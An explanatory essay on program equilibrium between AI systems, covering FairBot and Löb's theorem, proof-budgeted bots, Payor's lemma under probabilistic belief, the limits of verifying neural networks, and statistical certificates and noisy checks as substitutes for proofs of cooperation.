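# Statistical guarantees in place of proofs for cooperation between AI systems

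## How programs cooperate by proof, and why neural networks resist it

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory for games in which each player submits a computer program. Each program reads the other's code before choosing a move, so it can carry out promises of the form "I cooperate if you do". Such promises make cooperation stable in games where players who choose their moves directly would both defect. In one well-known version, a program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate too.

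AI systems are programs, so two companies could in principle show each other the code and weights of the systems that act for them. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, the Carnegie Mellon University researcher gives the example of a charity that could publish the source code of the AI system managing its donations. But nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network behaves. Statistical evidence, such as the results of many test runs, is the obvious replacement. Whether it is good enough depends on what the proof was needed for.

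### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Row defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written as T = 6 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 5 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection earns 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it dominates, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.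 Here, defecting on a cooperator gains a player 1 point, while mutual defection leaves each player 4 points worse off than mutual cooperation, but defection would dominate whatever the sizes of these differences.

In a program game, the payoffs stay the same, but players choose programs instead of actions. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some disk space to public use. If they can submit only "cooperate" or "defect", the game is the same as before. If the programs can read each other, each programmer can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

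When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 5. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. Tennenholtz proved a more general result the same way. In any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure against the most hostile play by the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 1.

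Two well-meaning copy-recognising programs defect on each other if their text differs at all. Oesterheld's examples are an extra space in one of the files, or a second author who writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but someone would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it.

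### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what its counterpart does rather than on how the counterpart's code is written. FairBot takes the counterpart's code as input and searches for a proof, in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), that the counterpart cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

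FairBot's behaviour against a program that always cooperates or always defects is easy to work out. Its behaviour against another FairBot seems circular, because each cooperates only if it proves that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, and the infinite regress of proofs about proofs seems to favour defection. A result in mathematical logic determines which outcome occurs.

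Löb's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system proves the sentence "if X is provable, then X is true", then it also proves X. So even a system that proves only true sentences can prove a sentence of this form only when it also proves X itself. For example, when X is "0 = 1", the sentence means that the system never proves 0 = 1, which is equivalent to the system being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

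For two FairBots, the sentence required by Löb's theorem follows directly from their code. In the notation used here, A stands for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", B for "the second cooperates with the first", and □A for "there is a proof of A". The argument by Barasz and colleagues has five steps.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and the first if it finds a proof of B. Anyone can read this off the code, so the formal system proves □A → B and □B → A.
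2. Together these give: if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of the joint statement "A and B" yields a proof of each half.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. That is the sentence Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of X. The system proves "A and B".

Since a proof exists, each FairBot finds one, and both cooperate. FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if it proves that its counterpart will cooperate. A program with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it proves that its counterpart will defect, defects against its own copy, and the copy does the same. The proof follows the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

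Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common. A real program must also stop searching for a proof at some point. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a bounded version called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which looks only at proofs up to a length k, its proof budget. Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough.

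FairBot is safe if its formal system is sound, meaning that every statement the system proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that its counterpart cooperates, so with a sound system it never cooperates with a defector and never receives the payoff of 0. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get the payoff of 6 by switching to another program. A player who switches gets 5 if the remaining FairBot cooperates, since the new program must then be cooperating too, and at most 1 if FairBot defects.

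FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it scores 5 when it could have scored 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as its main fault and construct a variant, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. A more practical limitation is the game's assumption that each player runs the code it hands over. A proof about that code offers no protection if the player runs something else.

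### What the proof supplies

Four properties of the proof do the work in this argument, and any substitute has to match them or make do without.

1. There are no false acceptances. With a sound system, FairBot never accepts a counterpart that then defects. It can err in the other direction, by defecting on a program that would have cooperated but whose cooperation has no proof within reach.
2. The proof concerns the actual input. FairBot establishes what its counterpart does when it faces this FairBot, in this game. A program that cooperates with 999 opponents in 1,000 and defects on FairBot has an excellent average, and FairBot defects on it.
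3. It answers the circularity of mutual prediction. If each program tried to predict the other by running it, each run would start another and neither would finish. Löb's theorem gives both programs an answer without either running the other.
4. A distrustful party can check it. A proof is a finite text, and a small program can go through it line by line. Who wrote it, and why, is irrelevant.

Being able to check a proof by computer has become more useful in practice. Formal proofs used to take experts months, but according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing them. Nobody has to trust the models, because the proof checker rejects a wrong proof. Duclaux and colleagues checked their own theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In a program game, the counterpart's owner could therefore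 supply the proof of cooperation, despite having the most reason to cheat. Finding the proof is no longer the bottleneck when the counterpart is a few lines of code, but with a large neural network the difficulty lies in what there is to prove.

### Why the method stops at large networks

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, write that proofs about the output of a large neural net may be "difficult or impossible", and instead study programs that run their opponents. Proofs about networks are difficult because a useful one has to cover a whole set of inputs. For a single known input, running the network proves what the output is, since the calculation is long but finite. But the relevant input is seldom known exactly. An AI agent acts on a prompt that may contain messages, documents and a description of the other party, and its owner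 will want to vary all of these.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines formal network verification as deciding whether a stated property holds for the network's output on every input in a stated set, whereas a test examines one input. Verification requires one formula for the set and one for the property, and neither exists for cooperation between AI systems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the property is "the output is C", but nobody has a formula that separates cooperative replies from others when a system negotiates in English.

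The set of inputs is no easier to state. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that verification is tractable only where the inputs have a compact description. Without one, the verifier must cover all texts up to some length. In the worst case, a method that only queries the model and never errs needs about as many queries as there are texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models read), there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens.

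Without a specification, people can still check that a network gives the same answer to similar inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which covers the annual competition for verification tools, includes one benchmark on language, with questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn them into vectors, and drew the smallest box that contains the vectors. The verifier must prove that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 units, gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box, and the tools do not verify the language model that produces the vectors.

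Exact verification can also take too much computation. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. A unit may be on for some of the network's inputs and off for others. An exact verifier may have to consider both cases for each such unit, so the number of cases can double with every one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that exact verification is NP-complete for these networks, which means that all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

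Methods that need less computation calculate upper and lower bounds layer by layer, but the bounds loosen from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example. If two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives twice the first input, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats the sum and difference as independent gives a range of −4 to 4. That range is correct but twice as wide as necessary. In a deep network, this slack can build up until the bounds are too wide to prove anything useful.

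Within these limits the tools do well. The winner of the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but the problems are narrow. Nearly a third come from the language benchmark with its 128-unit classifier, and many of the others involve checking whether a tiny change to one image can change an image classifier's answer. The largest network had 138 million parameters. The two networks in the benchmark for vision transformers (image models with the same basic architecture as language models) had only about 70,000 each, because the designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Ladner and colleagues still describe network verification as an open problem.

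*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proof about a real language model. It tries to certify that the preferred next token of the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that encode the input shift slightly. Certification over the full vocabulary succeeded on 20 of 50 samples. The permitted shift was 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. Computation time also rose steeply with model size. Certifying one internal attention pattern took about 22 seconds per sample on this model and about 2,700 on a model three times as large. The bounds for the whole network rest partly on an error term estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor, so part of the guarantee is statistical even for a model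 far smaller than current systems.

The verdicts are also harder to check than a proof in Lean. Most tools in the competition report "holds" without a proof that others could inspect, so a party that does not trust its counterpart would have to rely on the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one wrong verdict or failed to back up a claimed violation, though the winner did so only once.

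Finally, a neural network's weights can't be read like a program. The argument for FairBot begins with a rule that anyone can read in its code, that it cooperates if there is a proof. A trained network has no such line. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes neural strategies as opaque lists of parameters, and notes that many different lists can produce the same behaviour. The paper avoids the problem by having language models write each strategy as source code. Because comparing two files of weights is easy, exact copies of one network could still cooperate in Tennenholtz's way until one of them received further training.

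Researchers can sometimes recover the algorithm a neural network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer that picks the largest of a few numbers, and used that understanding to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. A better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what the paper calls "compounding structureless errors". The network's weights differ slightly from the ideal algorithm, and these small errors add up but have no pattern that a short proof could use.

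The difficulty comes from training, not from the network format itself. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks directly from plain-language descriptions, without training. They then certified 12 of them on every input in a stated domain, using at most a minute of computing time for each. One, which checks the validity of card numbers, is correct on all 10^16 possible inputs. These networks have at most about 195,000 weights, mostly simple numbers in a known arrangement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program would be simpler for a rule that stands alone. An AI system could perhaps pass its final choice through such a written network, but the network's inputs would still come from the trained part.

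### Statistical certificates

The remaining option for large networks is to run them and count the outcomes. A statistical certificate is a claim about a network's behaviour, based on random samples, with a stated probability of being wrong. Agarwal and colleagues construct one for a related purpose. Their procedure uses only samples of a model's output to test, at a chosen confidence level, whether the model matches a simpler machine to within a chosen tolerance.

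For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the examiner would first fix a distribution of inputs, such as a large collection of prompts that describe the game. The examiner would then draw some inputs at random, run the counterpart on each and count the defections. If there were few enough, the examiner would certify that the counterpart's defection rate e, the probability that it defects on an input from that distribution, is at most some bound, such as 1 in 1,000.

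Relying on such a certificate can go wrong in two ways. First, a correctly certified counterpart can still defect. One with a defection rate of 1 in 1,000 will do so occasionally, and the certificate does not identify the inputs that trigger it. Second, the certificate may be false, because a bad counterpart happened to behave well on the inputs drawn. The failure probability δ is an upper limit on the chance of this. With δ at 1 per cent, a counterpart whose defection rate exceeds the bound has at most a 1 per cent chance of obtaining a certificate on each attempt. This does not mean that 99 per cent of the certificates issued are true, because if every counterpart that applies is a bad one, every certificate issued is false, however small δ is.

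## Limited proof search and probabilistic belief

Statistical certificates give up proof altogether, but logicians have also studied two approaches that relax the proof requirement less. A program can search only for proofs up to a certain length, or it can cooperate when it assigns a high enough probability to its counterpart's cooperation. A length limit can make a program miss some chances to cooperate, but it never leads the program to cooperate with a defector. Probabilities are harder to use because Löb's theorem is false for them, and no one has yet developed a usable method from the best candidate to replace it.

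### Cooperation within a proof budget

DupocBot, the bounded version of FairBot, defects if it finds no proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. It is not obvious that two DupocBots can still cooperate. Each needs a proof of at most k symbols that the other will find such a proof, and a proof about another proof would seem to need more symbols than the one it describes. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the two would cooperate. All either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

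Critch answered it with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let X(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the formal system proves, for all k at once, that X(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then the system proves X(k) for every k above some threshold. For DupocBot, X(k) is "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its own copy", and f(k) is k. The supposition holds because it restates the program's code, so two DupocBots cooperate whenever their budget is above the threshold.

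*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the proof in four steps, which are given below with the proof lengths filled in.

1. For each k, construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a short proof, the two programs cooperate". "Short" means much shorter than k, but longer than the number k itself when written out.
2. Given a short proof of Ψ, the system can also prove that this short proof exists, by checking it line by line. Together, the two yield a proof of cooperation that still fits into k symbols.
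3. The programs cooperate if such a proof exists. So if Ψ has a short proof, they cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the argument up to this point proves Ψ.
4. That argument covers all k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k only adds the digits of k, about 20 in binary for a budget of a million. For large k the result is a short proof of Ψ, and the programs cooperate.

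Step 2 is the critical one, since checking a proof inside the system takes more symbols than the proof itself. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than the number of symbols needed to check a proof whose length is proportional to log k. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the proof's length in practical theorem provers. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is enough for the theorem, but the theorem still gives little information about any particular budget. Leaving constants aside, k overtakes the sixteenth power of its binary logarithm only at about 3 × 10^32. The real threshold may be far lower, but neither paper computes it.

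Critch's main result covers programs that differ from each other. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds, within its budget, a proof that its counterpart cooperates. The budget must include an allowance that grows with the length of the counterpart's code, because proofs about longer programs take more symbols. If the work of checking is proportional to length, an allowance that grows slightly faster than the code is sufficient. For any two fair programs, there is a threshold such that they cooperate whenever both budgets exceed it, even if one budget is far larger. The proof system has to prove that each program is fair, so the result does not apply to a neural network whose weights contain no rule for cooperating when it finds such a proof.

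### Missed cooperation is the only added error

In a sound system, anything proved within a budget is true. DupocBot is therefore unexploitable at every budget, even one too small to prove anything. But if the budget is too small to find a proof that exists, two DupocBots both defect and get 1 each instead of 5.

The results of Duclaux and colleagues reflect this asymmetry. Outcomes that follow from soundness alone hold at every proof budget k, while outcomes that require DupocBot to find a proof hold only when k is large enough. In the table, CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") has the opposite default to DupocBot.

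| DupocBot's counterpart | DupocBot plays | Counterpart plays | DupocBot's payoff | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | D | D | 1 | every k |
| Always cooperates | C | C | 5 | all large k |
| DupocBot | C | C | 5 | all large k |
| CupodBot | D | C | 6 | every k |

The match between DupocBot and CupodBot was one of the open problems that Critch, Dennis and Russell listed. Duclaux and colleagues solved it by symmetry. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, because their formal system treats the two actions alike. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects, and each of these statements becomes the other under the exchange. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have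 proved that CupodBot cooperates when CupodBot actually defected, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

CupodBot gets 0 as a result, and a larger budget does not help it as long as DupocBot has the same one. A program that cooperates by default can be exploited when it misses a proof. DupocBot's errors are harmless because it defects by default. A program that relies on tests must also choose a default for when the evidence is inconclusive.

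The Lean formalization of these results by Duclaux and colleagues has about 159,000 lines. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them over about two months. Lean checks every proof, so a sceptical reader only needs to judge whether ten basic definitions match the intended concepts.

The work also corrected Critch, Dennis and Russell's claim that a program called DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect". Its defection in turn makes that statement true, whatever the counterpart does, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof of the statement exists, so DIMCID defects against everyone when its budget for proof search is large enough.

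### The cost of proving that a search failed

Some programs cooperate only because one of their searches has found no proof. To predict such a program, DupocBot has to prove that no proof of a certain length exists. In principle the system can always do this by checking every text of that length, but the full check would take far more than k symbols to write out.

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that when a program's search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, what the program does as a result cannot always be proved in k symbols or fewer. When AntiBot plays against a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. No proof of at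 most k symbols can establish that it defects, because the search would have found that proof.

CupodTrollBot shows how the problem can prevent cooperation. It searches for a proof that its counterpart is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It therefore cooperates with DupocBot. But to establish this, DupocBot must prove, within its own budget of k, that CupodTrollBot's search with the same budget fails. If DupocBot finds this proof, both programs get 5. If not, it defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

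Nobody knows which of these happens. A proof within DupocBot's budget would answer an open question in logic, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. It concerns the statement "no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency in full, but it can prove this limited statement for each particular n. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of the proof must grow at least as fast as some positive power of n. It is not known whether about n symbols are enough.

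PrudentBot has the same problem. It must prove that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. If the counterpart also searches for proofs, this requires proving that the counterpart's search fails. Barasz and colleagues let their unbounded PrudentBot do this in a stronger formal system. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proof length is limited, only a higher limit would help. Their bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the proofs of failure fit into k symbols, and defects against both if they do not. So it is an open question whether two such programs get 5 each or 1 each, although neither can be exploited.

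### Why Löb's theorem fails for probable belief

A program with a limited budget for proof search still needs a proof before it cooperates. A program could instead cooperate when it assigns a probability above some threshold c, such as 0.9, to its counterpart's cooperation. If the counterpart's code fully determines what it does, this probability expresses uncertainty about a mathematical fact, much as a person can be 90 per cent sure of the result of a long calculation before finishing it.

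Write Pr(X) for the probability of X, and Bel(X) for "Pr(X) is greater than c". The natural plan is to repeat Löb's argument with Bel in place of □. Demski, in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows what goes wrong. Proofs of "X" and of "X implies Y" combine into a proof of Y, but beliefs do not combine so well:

1. "X implies Y" means the same as "Y is true or X is false", so its probability is at most Pr(Y) + Pr(not X).
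2. If Pr(X) is greater than c, then Pr(not X) is less than 1 − c.
3. If Pr(X implies Y) is also greater than c, it follows that Pr(Y) is greater than c − (1 − c), which is 2c − 1.

With c = 0.9, this guarantees only that Pr(Y) is above 0.8. No better guarantee is possible. If X is false in 10 per cent of cases, and X is true but Y false in another 10 per cent, then "X" and "X implies Y" each hold in 90 per cent of cases, and Y may hold in only 80 per cent. The guarantee falls by another 0.1 each time the program combines its conclusion with another belief held at 0.9, so it reaches zero after nine steps in total.

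Step 2 of Löb's argument combines beliefs in this way. A program that believes Ψ, and believes that it believes Ψ, has to conclude that both programs cooperate. The rule guarantees that conclusion only a probability above 0.8, but the programs need a probability above 0.9 to act, so the argument does not show that they cooperate.

*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) studies formal systems that assign probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities. One natural axiom says that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1, so an agent that is certain of something is certain that it is certain. Adding this axiom to the paper's basic system produces a contradiction.

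Löb's theorem is false for probabilistic belief, so a cleverer proof would not help. For example, any sensible system proves that the sentence 0 = 1 has probability 0, and therefore that Bel(0 = 1) is false. An "if" statement with a false first half is true, so the system also proves "if Bel(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem held for Bel, the system would therefore prove 0 = 1. This problem does not arise for ordinary provability, because a consistent system cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

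### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor offers another way to reach cooperation. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □X → X also proves X. Payor's lemma reaches the same conclusion from a proof of □(□X → X) → X, which means "if it is provable that a proof of X would make X true, then X is true".

To apply the lemma to a group of programs, let X be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove that the whole group would cooperate if there were a proof of X.

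The proof has six lines, each provable in the system, and uses two rules about provability. Necessitation means that if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Distributivity means that if "X implies Y" is provable, then a proof of X yields a proof of Y.

1. X → (□X → X). This is true whatever X is, since a true sentence follows from anything.
2. □X → □(□X → X), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
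3. □(□X → X) → X, the assumption.
4. □X → X, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□X → X), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. X, from lines 3 and 5.

The argument needs no self-referential sentence like Ψ, and it never moves from "X is provable" to "it is provable that X is provable". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* counts how many levels of imagined situations one has to work through to rule out defection, and finds two for Payor's lemma and four for Löb's theorem.

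For ordinary proofs, the gain is mostly simplicity. Löb's theorem makes □(□X → X) equivalent to □X, so checking one amounts to checking the other. A July 2026 follow-up to the Kripke frames post reports that the post's supposedly new program was just the original FairBot. With probabilities, the two conditions are no longer equivalent, so it matters which one a program checks.

Demski noticed that Payor's proof uses distributivity only in line 2, and only on an implication that the system has already proved. His probabilistic version therefore needs only two assumptions. The first is that if the system proves X, it also proves that Pr(X) = 1. The second is that if the system proves X → Y, it also proves that Pr(X) ≤ Pr(Y). The second assumption implies that if the system proves X → Y, it also proves Bel(X) → Bel(Y), with the same threshold c on both sides. Demski calls this weak distributivity.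 It is enough for line 2, so all six lines hold with Bel in place of □, for any c strictly between 0 and 1.

The sentence "If Bel(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" refutes a probabilistic Löb's theorem but not the new lemma. The sentence is provable, so it has probability 1, and the system believes it. When X is 0 = 1, the lemma's assumption requires a proof that believing this sentence implies 0 = 1, and a consistent system has no such proof.

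Only the trigger for cooperation is probabilistic in the lemma. It still requires a proof that the programs respond to the trigger as described, so in its current form it is no easier to apply to a trained network than Löb's theorem.

### The dispute over the assumptions

Demski presented the result with the words "too good to be true?" His assumptions are consistent on their own, since giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them. But he was unsure whether they stay consistent when combined with the other laws of probability in a system that can form sentences about its own probabilities.

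*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) claims that a known logic already satisfies them. Paul Christiano proposed this logic and developed it with three co-authors around the time of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. In Christiano's logic, the system has access to its own probabilities to any finite precision, but never exactly. If Pr(X) lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

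To derive Demski's rules, Kumar also assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the system proves it, which he took to be an observation about this logic. Demski objected in the comments on Kumar's post that this is false. Let L be the sentence "the probability of L is below 1". If Pr(L) were below 1, the system would be certain of that. Since that is what L states, Pr(L) would be 1, a contradiction. So Pr(L) must be 1, which makes L false, and a sound system cannot prove a false sentence.

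The objection applies to a step that Kumar's argument needs. He shows that "Bel(X)" has probability 1 and concludes that the system proves it, but this inference fails for L. Kumar later added a note to the post calling its framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of the core intuitions.

A system of Christiano's type is certain that Pr(L) is below 1, but also that it is above 0.9, 0.99 and every other ordinary number below 1. No ordinary number meets all these conditions. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every such system gives probability zero to arithmetic as mathematicians normally understand it, with no numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

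The work of Cieśliński and colleagues nevertheless answers Demski's question about consistency. Their basic system is consistent and includes the usual laws for adding probabilities. It has a rule that whatever it proves has probability 1, and it proves that if "X implies Y" has probability 1, then Pr(Y) is at least Pr(X). Together, these give both of Demski's assumptions. So the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma holds in at least one consistent system, without Kumar's extra premise. The system's strict limits on introspection don't affect this result, because the lemma doesn't need introspection.

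It is much less clear that a real program could use the lemma. Cieśliński and colleagues warn that even a proof that a statement has probability 1 gives no compelling reason to believe it. The program would also have to be certain of every theorem and reject every statement that the system refutes, and no computable set of probabilities meets both requirements. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs probabilities that have Christiano's property and that a program can approach by revising its guesses. Each guess eventually settles, but in general there is no way to tell when.

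*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) still presents Payor's lemma as the more promising basis for cooperation under uncertainty. Demski calls cooperation through Löb's theorem fragile because it can depend on which formal systems the programs use, even when each program is almost sure that both systems are sound. But he had not yet derived a decision procedure for the probabilistic case. The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still introduces this application with the words "If it works out".

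### Programs that cooperate only most of the time

The lemma assumes that every program always acts when its trigger condition holds. In the comments on Kumar's post, a reader called dranorter asked what happens if the system can prove only that each program probably does so. If each of three programs cooperates with a probability above 0.9 when its trigger condition holds, their chances of failure add up to less than 0.3. All three therefore cooperate with a probability above 0.7, however their failures are related. If the trigger refers to the weaker statement "joint cooperation has a probability above 0.7", the same six lines prove that statement.

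The guarantee for three programs is the sum of their probabilities minus 2. It is above zero as long as each probability is above two thirds, the figure dranorter gives. The same kind of loss defeats Löb's argument, but here it occurs once for each program and does not build up with each step of reasoning. For ten programs, the guarantee is zero if each probability is 0.9 and rises to 0.9 if each is 0.99.

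Demski agreed that this lets the method work with somewhat unreliable programs, but he pointed out that the modified lemma proves only that the system assigns a certain probability to joint cooperation, whereas the original proves that the programs cooperate. One should therefore expect cooperation only if the system's estimates are reasonably accurate.

### Credence, randomness and frequency

Whether such estimates are good is an empirical question, and three meanings of "probability" are easy to confuse when answering it. In Payor's lemma, a probability is a credence, or degree of confidence in a sentence, even though the sentence may describe a deterministic program.

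Randomness in a program is different from probabilistic belief about the program. Suppose a program draws a random number from 1 to 1,000 and defects if the number is 1. Its code sets the probability of defection at 1 in 1,000, and a short proof can establish that figure with certainty.

A sample of test runs measures a frequency. Consider a deterministic network that defects on exactly one of 1,000 possible prompts. If an examiner draws prompts uniformly, the network's defection rate e is 1 in 1,000, the same as for the program with the random draw. But someone who knows that the real game will use that one prompt should be certain that the network will defect.

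A measured frequency therefore supports a credence about the real game only if the input in that game is like another random draw from the distribution that the examiner sampled. This condition fails if the counterpart can tell a test from the real game. The examiner also needs some idea of how common bad counterparts are.

Payor's proof shows that the credence must also be in a particular sentence, the lemma's assumption about how the programs behave. Let H be this assumption, Bel(Bel(X) → X) → X, and suppose the programs have the same credences. The system proves the probabilistic form of line 2, Bel(X) → Bel(Bel(X) → X). So it also proves that H implies Bel(X) → X, and by weak distributivity Pr(Bel(X) → X) is at least Pr(H). If Pr(H) is above c, the trigger for cooperation is met, and if H is also true, the programs cooperate.

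So a credence in H above the threshold can replace a proof, provided that H is true. Test runs could in principle supply that credence, but they would have to put the counterpart in situations where the trigger is met and count how often it cooperates. Its answers to general questions about cooperation would be evidence for a different sentence. If H is false despite good test results, a program that follows this reasoning may cooperate with a defector and receive 0, an outcome that DupocBot avoids at every budget.

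## How much error a conditional cooperator can tolerate

A program that acts on statistical evidence may miss chances to cooperate and, unlike DupocBot, may also cooperate with a defector. Neither mistake has to be rare for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. With the payoffs of the running example, it can be an equilibrium even if the check on the counterpart misses four defectors in five. If cooperating with a single defector would be ruinous, the check can miss only a fraction of one per cent of defectors. The tolerable error rate also depends on both programs always acting on the result of the check.

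### A noisy check on the other program

Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, study players who have some chance of seeing through each other. They object that economic theory usually treats people as perfect liars, although a facial expression or a few pointed questions can give an intention away. Each player in their model picks a code of conduct, a rule that fixes what both players should do after every signal they might receive. For two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, events run in this order:

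1. Both players choose a program at the same time and commit to it.
2. Each program privately receives a signal, "same" or "different", about whether the two programs match.
3. Each program acts as its rule prescribes.

Each program receives the signal "different" with probability p if the programs match (the false alarm rate) and with probability q if they do not (the detection rate). In either case, the two programs' signals are independent.

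The agreed program cooperates after "same" and defects after "different". If both players submit it, there are four possible cases.

| Own signal | Counterpart's signal | Probability | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | (1 − p)² | 5 |
| same | different | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| different | same | p(1 − p) | 6 |
| different | different | p² | 1 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 5 − 4p.

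Now suppose that one player submits a program that always defects. The counterpart misses this with probability 1 − q and cooperates, which gives the defector 6. With probability q it notices and defects, which gives the defector 1. The average is 6 − 5q. No other departure does better, because defection dominates and, in this example, every departure runs the same risk of detection. Two copies of the agreed program are therefore in equilibrium if 5 − 4p ≥ 6 − 5q, which means

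q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

| False alarm rate p | Payoff from keeping to the program | Lowest detection rate q that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 20% |
| 1% | 4.96 | 20.8% |
| 5% | 4.80 | 24% |
| 10% | 4.60 | 28% |
| 25% | 4.00 | 40% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 60% |

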